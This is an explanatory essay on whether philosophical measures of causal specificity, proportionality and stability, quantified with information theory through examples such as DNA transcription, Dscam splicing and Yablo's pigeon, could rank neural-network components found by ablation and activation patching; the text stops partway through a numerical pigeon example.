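# Ranking the parts of a neural network by causal specificity, proportionality and stability

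## Causes, circuits and degrees of relevance

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which people explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the parts that produce it. A neural network is a layered calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets automatically. Its engineers can see all of these numbers and still be unable to explain a particular output. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the term "mechanistic interpretability" first came up in work on vision models. Much of the research now concerns language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for each possible next token.

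Researchers often explain a network's behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, by reporting that certain components produce it. They call these components and the connections between them a circuit. A component is either in the circuit or out of it, but the experiments used to identify the circuit measure each component's effect as a number. A few of these numbers are large, many are small, and hardly any are exactly zero.

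Biologists face a similar problem. Thousands of conditions affect whether a cell produces a given protein, yet biologists single out a few as the explanation. The philosopher James Woodward has described three properties that causes have to varying degrees and that help explain such choices: specificity, proportionality and stability. Other philosophers have since measured these properties with information theory. If the same measures work on the parts of a neural network, researchers might be able to rank the components that they now only list.

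### Woodward's test for a cause

Woodward's theory starts, roughly, from the idea that if C causes E, then someone who can change C in the right way can change E by doing so (*Causation and Manipulability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Most of the difficulty is in defining "the right way". Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm, so the needle's movement and the storm are correlated, but pushing the needle doesn't cause a storm. Or suppose patients recover after a doctor gives them a pill, but only because they expect to, and the chemical does nothing. The doctor has manipulated whether they take the drug, and recovery has followed, but the drug is not the cause.

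An intervention, in Woodward's technical sense, is a change that avoids both traps. It alone fixes the value of C, cutting C off from its usual causes. It does not affect E by any route that bypasses C, as the doctor's manner did, and it shares no cause with E that affects E by such a route. It also leaves the other causes of E as they were, except those that lie between C and E. In the usual notation, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(C = c) means that an intervention has set C to the value c. Some authors put a hat on the C instead.

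C causes E if some intervention on C changes E, given the background circumstances. This test gives a yes or no answer, and it is very permissive because one such intervention is enough. A dial with a hundred settings passes even if only one of them has an effect, and any change in E counts, however small.

A stricter version, for direct causes, requires that E change under an intervention on C while all other variables stay fixed. Millière and Buckner (2024) use this version in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* when they apply the idea to neural networks. The two versions can give different results. Suppose that raising C by one unit raises E by six directly and lowers it by six through an intermediate variable. Changing C alone then leaves E unchanged, but changing C while holding the intermediate variable fixed changes E. Geneticists meet a related problem when one group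 of genes becomes active only after another has failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they keep the backup group inactive and then vary the other group to find out what it does.

A factor can also pass the test and still be a poor explanation. Woodward discusses an example in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*. Samantha cannot read because prejudice against dark skin in her society keeps people like her out of school. Her genes for dark skin satisfy the minimal condition for a cause of her illiteracy. Most people would balk at calling those genes a cause, and one explanation is that the relation would disappear in a society without the prejudice.

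### Heads, neurons and learned features

To apply the test to a language model, a researcher has to choose C, which can be any part they can intervene on. Most work uses one of three kinds of part.

An attention head moves information between positions in a text. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds to it. For each token, a head calculates a set of weights over that token and the ones before it. It combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the token's vector. Each layer contains several heads working in parallel, and the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 in total. The weights are easy to display, but Millière and Buckner warn that such patterns alone explain little about how information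 flows through the network.

A neuron is a smaller part that multiplies each number in its input by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. Early work on image models suggested that individual neurons might encode attributes such as the colour red or a vertical edge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount how this idea came into doubt as networks grew larger and more complex.

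Many researchers turned instead to learned features as their unit. In a layer with a thousand neurons, the activations at one moment form a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions across many neurons. Only a thousand directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use such directions to encode more features than they have neurons. To look for these directions, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a few directions out of a large set. How many features they find and how narrow those features are depends partly on the experimenters' choices, and Williams and colleagues point out that the field has no principled way to decide between the results.

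### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means replacing a component's output and letting the rest of the computation run. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 after the words "The capital of France is". A researcher replaces one head's output with its average over many texts, and the probability falls to 0.55, so the head's effect score on this input is 0.25. The researcher could instead have used zero, or the head's output on a random text. The choice matters because many components never output zero in ordinary use, so a zero can give later layers an input unlike any in training, which may cause part of any resulting drop in probability.

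Activation patching needs two inputs, usually alike except in one respect. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and stores every component's output, then runs it on the sentence about France, replacing one head's output with the stored one. If the probabilities shift from "Paris" towards "Rome", the head was passing on information about which country the sentence named. Ablation shows that an output mattered, and patching can also show which difference between two inputs it mattered for.

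Both operations are instances of do(C = c), and they are unusually easy to perform in a network. The researcher can set a head's output exactly, affect the rest of the network only through that output, and rerun the same input as often as needed. Features are harder to change in isolation, because if two directions are only nearly perpendicular, pushing the activations along one also moves them slightly along the other.

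Intervening is useful because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to decode some property from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might recover the word they spelled from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond uses it.

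### How a cut-off makes a circuit

The simplest method for finding a circuit starts with a behaviour and a score for it, such as the probability of the right answer. The researcher ablates or patches each component in turn, keeps those whose effect exceeds a cut-off, and then ablates everything else at once to see whether the kept components still produce the behaviour. More elaborate methods also score the connections between components or search through subsets of them, but they still require a rule for deciding from the scores what belongs in the circuit.

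If five heads have effect scores of 0.41, 0.38, 0.09, 0.07 and 0.01, a cut-off of 0.05 gives a circuit of four heads, 0.08 gives three, and 0.10 gives two, although the network is the same. The 0.08 cut-off treats the heads at 0.41 and 0.09 as equal members and excludes the head at 0.07, even though 0.07 is much closer to 0.09 than 0.09 is to 0.41. The scores would also change if the researcher chose different texts, a different replacement value or a different measure of success. These choices don't make the circuit false, but a list of its members omits most of what the experiment measured.

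### Craver's test for a working part

Circuit membership might have a firmer basis than a cut-off. Philosophers of neuroscience have asked what makes some parts of an organism, but not others, components of the mechanism for a particular behaviour. They call this relation constitutive relevance. The best-known test for it is mutual manipulability, from Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*.

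*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich) restates the test as three conditions that together are enough to establish relevance. The component must be part of the system, some change to the component's activity must change the system's behaviour (bottom-up), and some change to the system's behaviour must change the component's activity (top-down). *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes Craver's condition for irrelevance, which is that a component is irrelevant if manipulation fails in both directions. If manipulation works in only one direction, the test doesn't settle whether the component is relevant.

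Research on spatial memory in rodents supplies examples of both directions. *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver 2002) uses it to classify experiments that link one level of a mechanism to another. In the early 1970s O'Keefe and Dostrovsky put rats in a maze and recorded from neurons in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory. Certain cells fired in bursts whenever the rat entered a particular place facing a particular way. This is top-down evidence, because the researchers engaged the behaviour and observed the part. Craver notes that it is inconclusive, since the firing and the navigation might both be effects of something else.

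Bottom-up evidence came in 1996, when several teams deleted the gene for one receptor in a single region of the mouse hippocampus. Normal mice quickly learned to swim straight to a platform hidden under water, but the altered mice swam about at random, and their place-sensitive cells responded to larger, less sharply defined areas. Because deleting a gene can also damage cells in ways unrelated to memory, a third group of researchers instead gave adult mice more of a receptor component that is common in young mice. These mice learned faster and remembered for longer.

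The same two directions exist in a language model. If a text contains "Mrs Ferrars" and later "Mrs" again, many models give "Ferrars" a high probability as the next token. Heads known as induction heads contribute to this. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head puts much of its attention weight on the token that followed the earlier occurrence. To test the top-down direction, one runs the model on a text with a repetition and another without, and checks whether the head's attention weights change accordingly. To test the bottom-up direction, one ablates the head and checks whether the probability of the repeated word falls. Patching the head's output from the repetitive text into a run on the other text would correspond to the experiment with the faster-learning mice.

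Philosophers dispute whether the top-down half makes sense as Craver first stated it, since nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts. Craver and colleagues now describe it as an intervention on the conditions that start the behaviour, which in a language model means choosing the input.

Nearly every head's output varies with the input, and ablating nearly any head changes the output probabilities by some amount. If any change is enough, much of the network passes the test in both directions, and the researcher must still decide how large a change should count in order to draw a boundary.

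### Three properties that come in degrees

According to Weber's *Coherent Causal Control*, traditional work on causation mostly tried to separate causal relations from non-causal ones. A newer debate in the philosophy of biology takes it for granted that certain factors are causes and compares them with one another. Woodward's 2010 treatment of stability, proportionality and specificity is a central text in that debate.

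A causal relationship is stable to the extent that it persists when background conditions change. Background conditions are everything besides the cause itself that could alter its effect. For an attention head, these include the other heads and the input text.

Proportionality is how well a description of a cause fits the differences that matter to its effect. A description fits badly if it contains distinctions that make no difference to the effect, or if it lumps together states of the cause that lead to different effects.

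Specificity has two senses. A cause has fine-grained influence when many of its values lead to many different values of the effect, as with a dial rather than an on-off switch. One-to-one specificity is how close a causal relationship comes to the ideal of one cause with one effect.

Interpretability researchers sometimes call a head "specific" in another sense, when ablating it harms one task but not others. This property, task selectivity, resembles one-to-one specificity, but a task-selective head could still work like a crude switch.

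Woodward cautions that two causes may each have an unstable and unspecific relation to an effect while their combination has a stable and specific one. For example, a staircase lamp may have a switch on each floor. Whether the lamp is on when the downstairs switch is up depends on the upstairs switch, but the two positions together determine whether it is on. A researcher who scores attention heads one at a time could miss heads that combine in this way.

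A high score also does not make a cause more important. Smoking is far from the one-to-one ideal because it has many different effects, but since nearly all of them are bad, their number is a strong reason to do something about smoking. Woodward claims only that stable and specific relationships offer a different kind of control from unstable and unspecific ones. Treating a ranking of heads by specificity as a ranking by relevance to a behaviour would therefore require a further argument.

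### Entropy and mutual information

To compare degrees one needs a unit, and the usual one is the bit. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, and for a variable X the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A fair four-sided die has 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions it takes to find out the result ("Is it above two?", then one more). A loaded coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

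Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Imagine that someone rolls the four-sided die behind a screen, then lays a coin on the table, heads up for an even roll and tails up for an odd one. Before hearing the roll, an onlooker has 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin, and afterwards none, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the person is careless and lays the coin the wrong way up one time in four, about 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information drops to 0.19.

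It works equally well backwards. With a careful person behind the screen, seeing the coin cuts the uncertainty about the die from 2 bits to 1, again a gain of 1 bit. But the coin does not cause the roll, because turning the coin over by hand does not change the die.

Interventional mutual information, written I(E; do(C)), removes this symmetry. It is the average number of bits gained about E by setting C to values drawn from a chosen distribution. Setting the die by hand, with each face equally likely, still gives 1 bit about the coin, but setting the coin gives 0 bits about the die.

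Such a measure can be zero for a cause that passes Woodward's test, as in the case of the staircase lamp. Suppose the lamp is on whenever exactly one of its two switches is up, and a fair coin toss decides the position of the upstairs switch. Flipping the ground-floor switch changes the lamp every time, so that switch is a cause. But knowing only that the ground-floor switch is now up doesn't help anyone predict whether the lamp is on, so the interventional mutual information is 0 bits. For the two switches together it is 1 bit, because their positions determine whether the lamp is on.

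In a language model, C would be the output of a head, a neuron or a feature, and E would be the token the model produces. Can measures like these rank such components by relevance, and would the ranking remove the need to draw a boundary around the circuit?

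## A radio dial and a DNA sequence: specificity measured in bits

A radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect whether someone hears the news. Both are causes by Woodward's test, because changing either can change what comes out of the speaker. But the dial selects among programmes, while the switch only turns the selected programme on or off. Woodward's radio example illustrates specificity in the first sense, fine-grained influence.

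Biologists seem to make a similar distinction when they say that DNA carries information. A cell needs many other molecules to make a protein, and supporters of developmental systems theory, a school of thought in the philosophy of biology, argue against assuming that DNA is special. Their principle of causal parity holds that any standard used to single out DNA must also be applied to the rest of the cell. One possible standard is that DNA works like the dial and most of the other molecules work like the switch, but applying it to a whole cell requires a way to measure specificity.

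### From a condition to a number

Woodward's condition for fine-grained influence, which he labels INF, concerns the mapping from the possible states of a cause to those of its effect. Weber (2016) quotes it at length in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*. Cause and effect must each have several possible states. A given state of the cause should always, or nearly always, lead to the same state of the effect. Not too many states of the cause should lead to the same state of the effect, and most states of the effect should be produced by some state of the cause. The mapping has to hold under interventions, and the time and place of the effect should depend in a similar way on the time and place of the cause.

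The label is short for "influence", an idea Woodward took from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis used it to define causation itself, but Woodward treats it as a property that only some causal relationships have.

Suppose the radio's dial has eight positions, one for each station. Counting silence, a listener might hear nine things. With the switch on, turning the dial can produce eight of them. Flicking the switch without moving the dial can produce only two, so the switch cannot produce "most" states of the effect. A dial with 800 stations would have even finer influence, but words such as "many" and "most" cannot express how much finer.

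Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed interventional mutual information as the scale:

I(E; do(C)) = H(E) − H(E | do(C)).

Here H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect when someone secretly sets the cause at random from a chosen distribution. H(E | do(C)) is the average uncertainty that remains after they reveal the setting. A cause scores high if its different settings reliably produce many different effects. No cause can score more than its own entropy, so a two-position switch scores at most 1 bit.

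### Four DNA sequences and one enzyme

The simplest example that Griffiths and colleagues work through is transcription, in which an enzyme called RNA polymerase copies a stretch of DNA into RNA. Bourrat (2018), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, restates it with all its probabilities. The DNA has one of four sequences, each equally likely, and the polymerase is present half of the time. When it is present, the cell makes the RNA that matches the DNA. When it is absent, the cell makes none. The effect therefore has five possible values: four kinds of RNA with a probability of 1/8 each, and no RNA with a probability of 1/2. Its entropy is

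H(RNA) = 4 × (1/8 × 3) + 1/2 × 1 = 2 bits.

If an experimenter sets the DNA to one sequence, the result is either the matching RNA or nothing, with even odds. That leaves 1 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty about the result, so the specificity of DNA is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

If the experimenter controls the polymerase instead and the enzyme is present, four kinds of RNA are equally likely, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. If the enzyme is absent, there is certainly no RNA, which leaves 0 bits. The average is 1 bit, so polymerase also scores 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

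The two causes get the same score, even though only the DNA determines which RNA the cell makes. Now suppose the polymerase is always present. The four kinds of RNA are equally likely, so H(RNA) is still 2 bits. Setting the DNA removes all of this uncertainty and scores 2 bits, while setting the polymerase removes none and scores 0 because it has only one possible value.

The same arithmetic works for other numbers. If there are n equally likely sequences and the polymerase is present with probability p, DNA scores p × log₂ n bits, and polymerase scores as many bits as the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For four sequences this gives:

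| Polymerase present | DNA (bits) | Polymerase (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 50% of the time | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% of the time | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| Always | 2.00 | 0 |

The chemistry and the probability of each DNA sequence are the same in every row. Changing only how often the enzyme is present changes both scores and can reverse their order. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. The table shows that specificity also depends on the distribution over the other causes.

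### When zero bits means no cause

Polymerase scores 0 in the last row, but it is still a cause by Woodward's test because removing it would stop transcription. Three members of the same team claimed in 2017 that Woodward's criterion for causation is formally equivalent to non-zero specificity, and this case is a problem for that claim.

Any variable C with a score above zero for an effect E is a cause of E. If setting C provides any information about E, then at least two settings of C give E different probabilities, so switching between them is an intervention that makes a difference to E. The other half of the equivalence, that every cause has a score above zero, holds only under certain conditions.

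One condition is that every setting of the cause has a nonzero probability. Polymerase scores 0 in the last row because the distribution gives "absent" zero probability. Making all settings equally likely satisfies this condition.

The baseline also matters, because H(E) has to be the uncertainty about the effect when someone sets the cause at random, not when nobody intervenes. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, show that if the undisturbed system is the baseline, a real cause can leave the average entropy unchanged. For example, a machine might lay down a coin that shows heads nine times in ten when a lever is down, and tails nine times in ten when the lever is up. The lever stays down unless someone moves it. The uncertainty about the coin is then 0.47 bits when nobody touches the machine, and still 0.47 bits after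 someone sets the lever either way. The difference is 0, although the lever has a large effect on the coin. If the baseline is instead a lever that someone sets up or down with even odds, the coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the lever scores 0.53 bits.

Finally, background conditions have to stay fixed. The staircase lamp's downstairs switch scored 0 bits because a coin toss set the upstairs switch. With the upstairs switch fixed in either position, the downstairs switch scores 1 bit. Woodward's test includes the same restriction.

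Someone experimenting on a neural network can choose the settings and the baseline, but usually averages over many texts, each of which is a different background. A head that makes a certain word more likely on half the texts and less likely by the same amount on the other half could score 0 on average while affecting every text. A score of 0 is therefore safe evidence that a head does nothing only if the head scores 0 on each text separately.

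### Which values should count?

Philosophers have proposed three ways to choose the distribution. The simplest is to make all possible values of the cause equally likely. Bourrat considers this the best match for Woodward's original idea, because it favours no value over any other, and it suits questions about what a cause could do.

It also requires a list of the possible values, and some physically possible values are very strange. To translate RNA into protein, a cell uses adapter molecules that match each group of three RNA letters to an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. Weber imagines an intervention that changes these matches after every step. The adapters could then produce an enormous range of proteins from a single RNA sequence, making them potentially as specific as DNA. No cell works like this, and Weber sees no reason for biologists to care about such possibilities.

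The philosopher C. Kenneth Waters argues that biologists are often interested in causes that actually vary in a population and so explain its actual differences. On this approach, the distribution reflects how often each value of a cause occurs in the population. If every cell has polymerase and the cells differ in their DNA, DNA gets the whole score. Weber objects that such scores depend so heavily on how common each value is in one population that causes are hard to compare across populations. He also points out that Waters required only that many of a cause's values occur in the population, not all of them, so unrealised values may still contribute to specificity on Waters's account.

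Weber instead includes only values that a "biologically normal" intervention could produce. Such an intervention must have a non-negligible probability of occurring through natural processes and be compatible with the normal functioning of the rest of the organism. A mutation that changes one letter of DNA qualifies, but the constantly changing adapters do not.

The same choice arises for an attention head, whose output is a list of numbers that an experimenter can set to anything. If every possible list were equally probable, almost all of them would be outputs that the head never produces. Recording the head's outputs on a collection of texts shows how they actually vary, but only for that collection. A criterion like Weber's would probably exclude zero ablation for any head that never outputs zero in ordinary use.

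Even after someone has chosen a distribution, a ranking in bits can differ from a ranking by size of effect. *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity* (Lüchinger 2022) compares specificity in bits with probabilistic difference-making, which is roughly how much an explanation changes how strongly one should expect what it explains. Lüchinger calculated both for 729 probability distributions, each with a two-valued cause and a two-valued effect. The two measures tended to rise and fall together, but with many exceptions. In one case, switching the cause changes the probability of the effect from 0.8 to 0.1, and the cause scores 0.38 bits. In another, the probability changes more, from 0.1 to 0.9, but the cause scores only 0.36 bits. Lüchinger's measure of difference-making reverses this ranking, giving the first case 0.50 and the second 0.56.

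The second case scores lower in bits partly because one value of the cause occurs only a fifth of the time, which limits how much anyone can learn from the setting. Effect scores from ablation are differences in probability, so ranking heads by bits instead could put a head with a large but rarely needed effect below one with a smaller effect that varies more often.

### One gene with 38,016 products

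After copying a gene into RNA, many cells cut out some stretches and join the rest. In alternative splicing, different cells keep different stretches, so one gene can produce several proteins. The fruit-fly gene Dscam, which codes for a protein on the surface of neurons, is an extreme case. Its RNA has 38,016 splice variants, each of which can produce a different protein.

Griffiths and colleagues used Dscam to test whether DNA is always the more specific cause. Their population was the neurons in one fly's brain. Treating the splice variants as equally likely, they gave splicing a score of log₂ 38,016, or about 15.2 bits. DNA scored 0 because it is the same in all these neurons.

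Other cases are less lopsided. Humans have two genes related to Dscam, each with three splice variants, so splicing scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and DNA scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The team also did the calculation for a class of vertebrate proteins that help cells stick together, using round figures of 100 genes with 150 splice variants each. Splicing scored 7.2 bits and DNA 6.6. In these examples at least, actual variation does not give DNA the special status biologists have assigned it.

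The figure of 15.2 bits assumes that all the variants are equally common, an assumption Weber criticises. Griffiths and colleagues said they were measuring actual variation, but they lacked data on how common each variant is. Real frequencies are unlikely to be equal. If half of the neurons used a single variant and the other half used the rest equally, the score would fall to about 8.6 bits. That would still be well above DNA's 0, so the ranking within this population does not depend on the assumption.

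### Weber's reply

Weber accepts the measure but applies it to the biologically normal range. Griffiths and colleagues had suggested that this range might be large for splicing too, because the splicing machinery changes over evolutionary time. Weber disagrees. Splicing enzymes find the places to cut by recognising short signals in the RNA. If the enzymes evolved to recognise different signals, this gene's RNA would almost certainly not contain the new signals in suitable places, and splicing would stop. Mutations that create new signals or rearrange the gene don't count as changes in splicing, because they change the RNA that the machinery works on. Weber concludes that splicing has no unused variation, so its score over the normal range is also 15.2 bits.

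DNA has a great deal of unused variation. Weber considers a coding sequence of 999 letters, which is about the average length. Three letters code for one amino acid, so the sequence specifies a protein of 333 amino acids. With 20 amino acids possible at each position, there are 20³³³ possible proteins. If all of them are equally likely, DNA scores 333 × log₂ 20, or about 1,439 bits (Weber gives 1,441.6, a small arithmetic error).

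Hardly any of these proteins will ever exist, so Weber also works out a much more modest case. Suppose that mutations change only two of the 333 amino acids, something that could happen within a few generations. There are 333 × 332 / 2 = 55,278 ways to choose the two positions and, on Weber's count, 20² ways to fill them. The score is

log₂ (55,278 × 400) ≈ 24.4 bits,

which is well above the 15.2 bits for splicing. The count of 20² is slightly generous, since it includes leaving an amino acid as it was, and a single-letter mutation cannot turn every amino acid into every other. But choosing the two positions is already worth about 15.8 bits, so the comparison would come out the same way with far fewer substitutions.

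It depends much more on treating all the double mutants as equally likely. Biological normality determines which values to include, but not how much weight each should get. Suppose one cell in a thousand has a double mutation and the others have the original sequence. DNA then scores about 0.04 bits. If the aim is to describe a population, Weber's own objection to the splicing figures, that equal frequencies are unrealistic, applies at least as strongly here.

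Weber instead wants to know what a cause could do within realistic limits, and for that purpose his calculation does give a reason to treat DNA as special. But mutations that might have occurred in a fly's ancestors do little to explain why two of its neurons carry different surface proteins, and the splicing score is more relevant to that question. The two sides therefore agree on the formula and mostly disagree about which differences need explaining.

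### A match between values

Interventional mutual information can also give equal scores to causes that differ in the second sense of specificity, which is how close a relation comes to having one cause for each effect. Bourrat compares two strains of bacteria. In one strain, a gene has four equally likely variants, two of which make the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. In the other, it has two variants, one of which gives resistance. Setting the variant always determines whether the bacteria are resistant, so the gene scores 1 bit in both strains. But replacing one variant with another changes the outcome every time in the strain with two variants and only two times in three in the strain with four.

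To capture this difference, Bourrat uses the variation of information:

VI(E; do(C)) = H(E | do(C)) + H(do(C) | E).

H(E | do(C)) is the uncertainty about the effect that remains once we know how the cause was set. H(do(C) | E) is the uncertainty about how the cause was set that remains once we know only the effect. Their sum is 0 when each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect and vice versa, so a low sum means high specificity. The sum is 0 for the strain with two variants. It is 1 bit for the strain with four, because seeing that the bacteria are resistant still leaves two equally likely variants.

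In the transcription example with four sequences, setting the DNA leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the RNA. Observing RNA identifies the DNA sequence, but observing no RNA leaves all four sequences possible, so the average uncertainty about the DNA is also 1 bit. The total for DNA is therefore 2 bits. The total for polymerase is 1 bit, because the presence or absence of RNA always shows whether the enzyme was present.

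A cause with more possible values tends to have a higher total simply because there is more to be uncertain about. Bourrat therefore divides by the joint entropy, the uncertainty about cause and effect taken together, which gives a number between 0 (a perfect match) and 1 (no match). This is 2/3 for DNA and 1/2 for polymerase, so polymerase comes out as the more one-to-one specific of the two. The order reverses when the number of possible DNA sequences goes above about 9.4:

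| Possible sequences | Mutual information, DNA | Mutual information, polymerase | Normalised VI, DNA | Normalised VI, polymerase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

These numbers also depend on how finely one describes the cause. If a biologist lumps the four gene variants in the first strain into "resistant" and "not resistant", that strain's variation of information drops to 0 and the two strains look the same. Bourrat proposes choosing a level of detail that suits a whole class of similar experiments and using it for every case in that class.

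Bourrat's measure concerns the values of one cause and one effect. Bourrat says explicitly that it does not count how many separate effects a cause has, though the phrase "one cause, one effect" can suggest this. Woodward mostly discussed one-to-one specificity as a relation between variables. In that sense, smoking has low specificity because it has many effects, and so does lung cancer because asbestos causes it too. Calculating Bourrat's measure for smoking and lung cancer, however, provides no information about heart disease.

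Bourrat connects the two ideas by noting that several variables can be merged into one with more values. But merging them does not make the measure a count of effects. Suppose a switch turns five lamps on and off together. Merging the lamps gives a single effect with 32 possible values, one for each combination of on and off, but only "all on" and "all off" occur. Each switch position corresponds to exactly one of these two values, so the variation of information is 0, the same as for a switch that controls a single lamp.

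An attention head that five tasks depend on could get a perfect score in the same way. Variation of information therefore can't replace measuring task selectivity, which requires testing the head on each task separately.

### Permissive and instructive causes

Embryologists draw a distinction similar to the one between switch and dial. The optic vesicle, an early stage of the eye, sends a signal that makes nearby tissue develop into a lens. Biologists call this signal an instructive cause. The molecules that physically support the cells are also necessary, but they are permissive causes because they only allow the lens to develop. Woodward suggested that specificity could help clarify the difference.

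Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, argued that comparing the specificity of two causes is not enough. Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, replied using a version of Calcott's example, a radio that has eight stations and is on half of the time. It has the same structure as the transcription example, where the dial corresponds to DNA and the switch to polymerase. The dial scores 1.5 bits and the switch 1 bit, a rather small gap given how obviously their roles differ.

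Calcott proposed a hierarchical analysis, which holds one cause at a fixed value while measuring the other's influence, then repeats this for other fixed values. The eight-station dial scores 3 bits with the switch on and 0 with it off, while the switch scores 1 bit at every position of the dial, so only the dial's influence depends on how the other cause is set.

Bourrat thinks a direct comparison is enough if it includes both senses of specificity. On this view, a permissive cause has lower mutual information and a higher normalised variation of information than the instructive cause it works with. With 16 stations, the switch meets both conditions. With eight, it fails the second, because its normalised variation of information is 0.60 and the dial's is 0.625. Bourrat accepts that the distinction loses its appeal for a dial with fewer than ten positions.

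That is an odd result, since a switch does the same job on an eight-station radio as on a 16-station one. The result also depends on how often the radio is on. If a four-station radio is on nine-tenths of the time, the dial scores 1.8 bits and the switch 0.47. The normalised variation of information is 0.27 for the dial and 0.79 for the switch, so the switch now counts as permissive. Calcott's analysis avoids this dependence by measuring the dial separately with the switch on and off, but the number of measurements grows quickly when there are more than two causes. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads. Even if each head had only two settings, there would be 2¹⁴³ combinations of the other heads' settings under which to measure any one head.

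## A pigeon trained to peck at red: proportionality and the choice of variable

Sorting the gene variants in Bourrat's bacteria into two groups changed the gene's specificity score, so anyone measuring specificity must first decide how finely to divide a cause's values. Proportionality, the fit between a cause's description and its effect, is a standard for deciding this.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the usual example in 1992. A pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did it peck because the target was scarlet, or because the target was red?

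Most people prefer to say that red, rather than scarlet, caused the pecking. Yablo's informal explanation is that a cause should include all the detail relevant to its effect and nothing irrelevant. Some philosophers treat the claim about scarlet as false. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, treats it as true but less informative, and shows that its truth depends on how one reads the test for a cause. Scarlet counts as a cause if the test requires only that some change to another colour would stop the pecking, since a change to blue would stop it. It does not count if every such change must stop the pecking, because the pigeon would still peck at crimson. Woodward considers neither reading more correct, but mostly uses the permissive one and then uses proportionality to separate better causal claims from worse ones.

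### Woodward's two formulations

Woodward's 2010 formulation has two clauses. Clause (a) requires the description of the cause to convey accurate information about when each state of the effect will occur. Clause (b) requires the description to convey only that information, so that different states of the cause correspond to different states of the effect.

"Red or not red" satisfies both clauses. "Scarlet or not scarlet" fails clause (a), because knowing that a target is not scarlet isn't enough to predict whether the pigeon will peck at it. A complete list of shades satisfies clause (a) but fails clause (b), because it distinguishes scarlet from crimson even though the pigeon pecks at both.

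In 2018 Woodward dropped clause (b) in response to a counterexample by the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose Y depends on X through a formula that gives Y = 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is in fact 3, it seems acceptable to say that this caused Y to be 6. But clause (b) counts against this claim, because changing X from 3 to 22 would not change Y.

The revised formulation ranks true causal claims about the same effect by how fully they represent what the effect depends on. Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* quotes the version in Woodward's 2021 book *Causation with a Human Face*, under which a causal claim should avoid both falsity (claiming a dependence that does not exist) and omission (leaving out one that does).

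Under this version, "red" is no longer better than the complete list of shades, because someone who lists every shade and states which ones lead to pecking has left nothing out. Woodward now maintains only that the coarser description is no worse, so people are free to use it. It is no worse because of a relation he calls conditional irrelevance. Given whether the target is red, further changes of shade make no difference to the pecking. Similarly, given the temperature and volume of a thin gas, the positions of the individual molecules make almost no difference to its pressure.

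Many philosophers had hoped that proportionality would show why an explanation in biology or psychology can be better than one in fundamental physics. According to the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, Woodward's revision gives up that ambition. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, is not convinced that Shapiro and Sober's example justifies the revision.

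Hitchcock gives a reason for sometimes preferring the finer description. Suppose a picture hook can hold 20 pounds, and a 32-pound picture falls off the wall. "More than 20 pounds" fits the fall perfectly, but it is useless for working out the shipping cost or whether one person can lift the picture. The weight in pounds can be used to work out all three, provided that one also states how each effect depends on it. Woodward agrees, and suggests that proportionality should probably apply to groups of variables instead of single cause-effect pairs.

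### Eight shades

The two formulations disagree in the following numerical example. Suppose an experimenter shows the pigeon one of eight equally likely shades, four of which are red. The pigeon pecks half of the time, so the uncertainty about the effect is 1 bit. The experimenter could describe the cause with any of three variables: Red (red or not), Scarlet (scarlet or not) and Shade (which of the eight).

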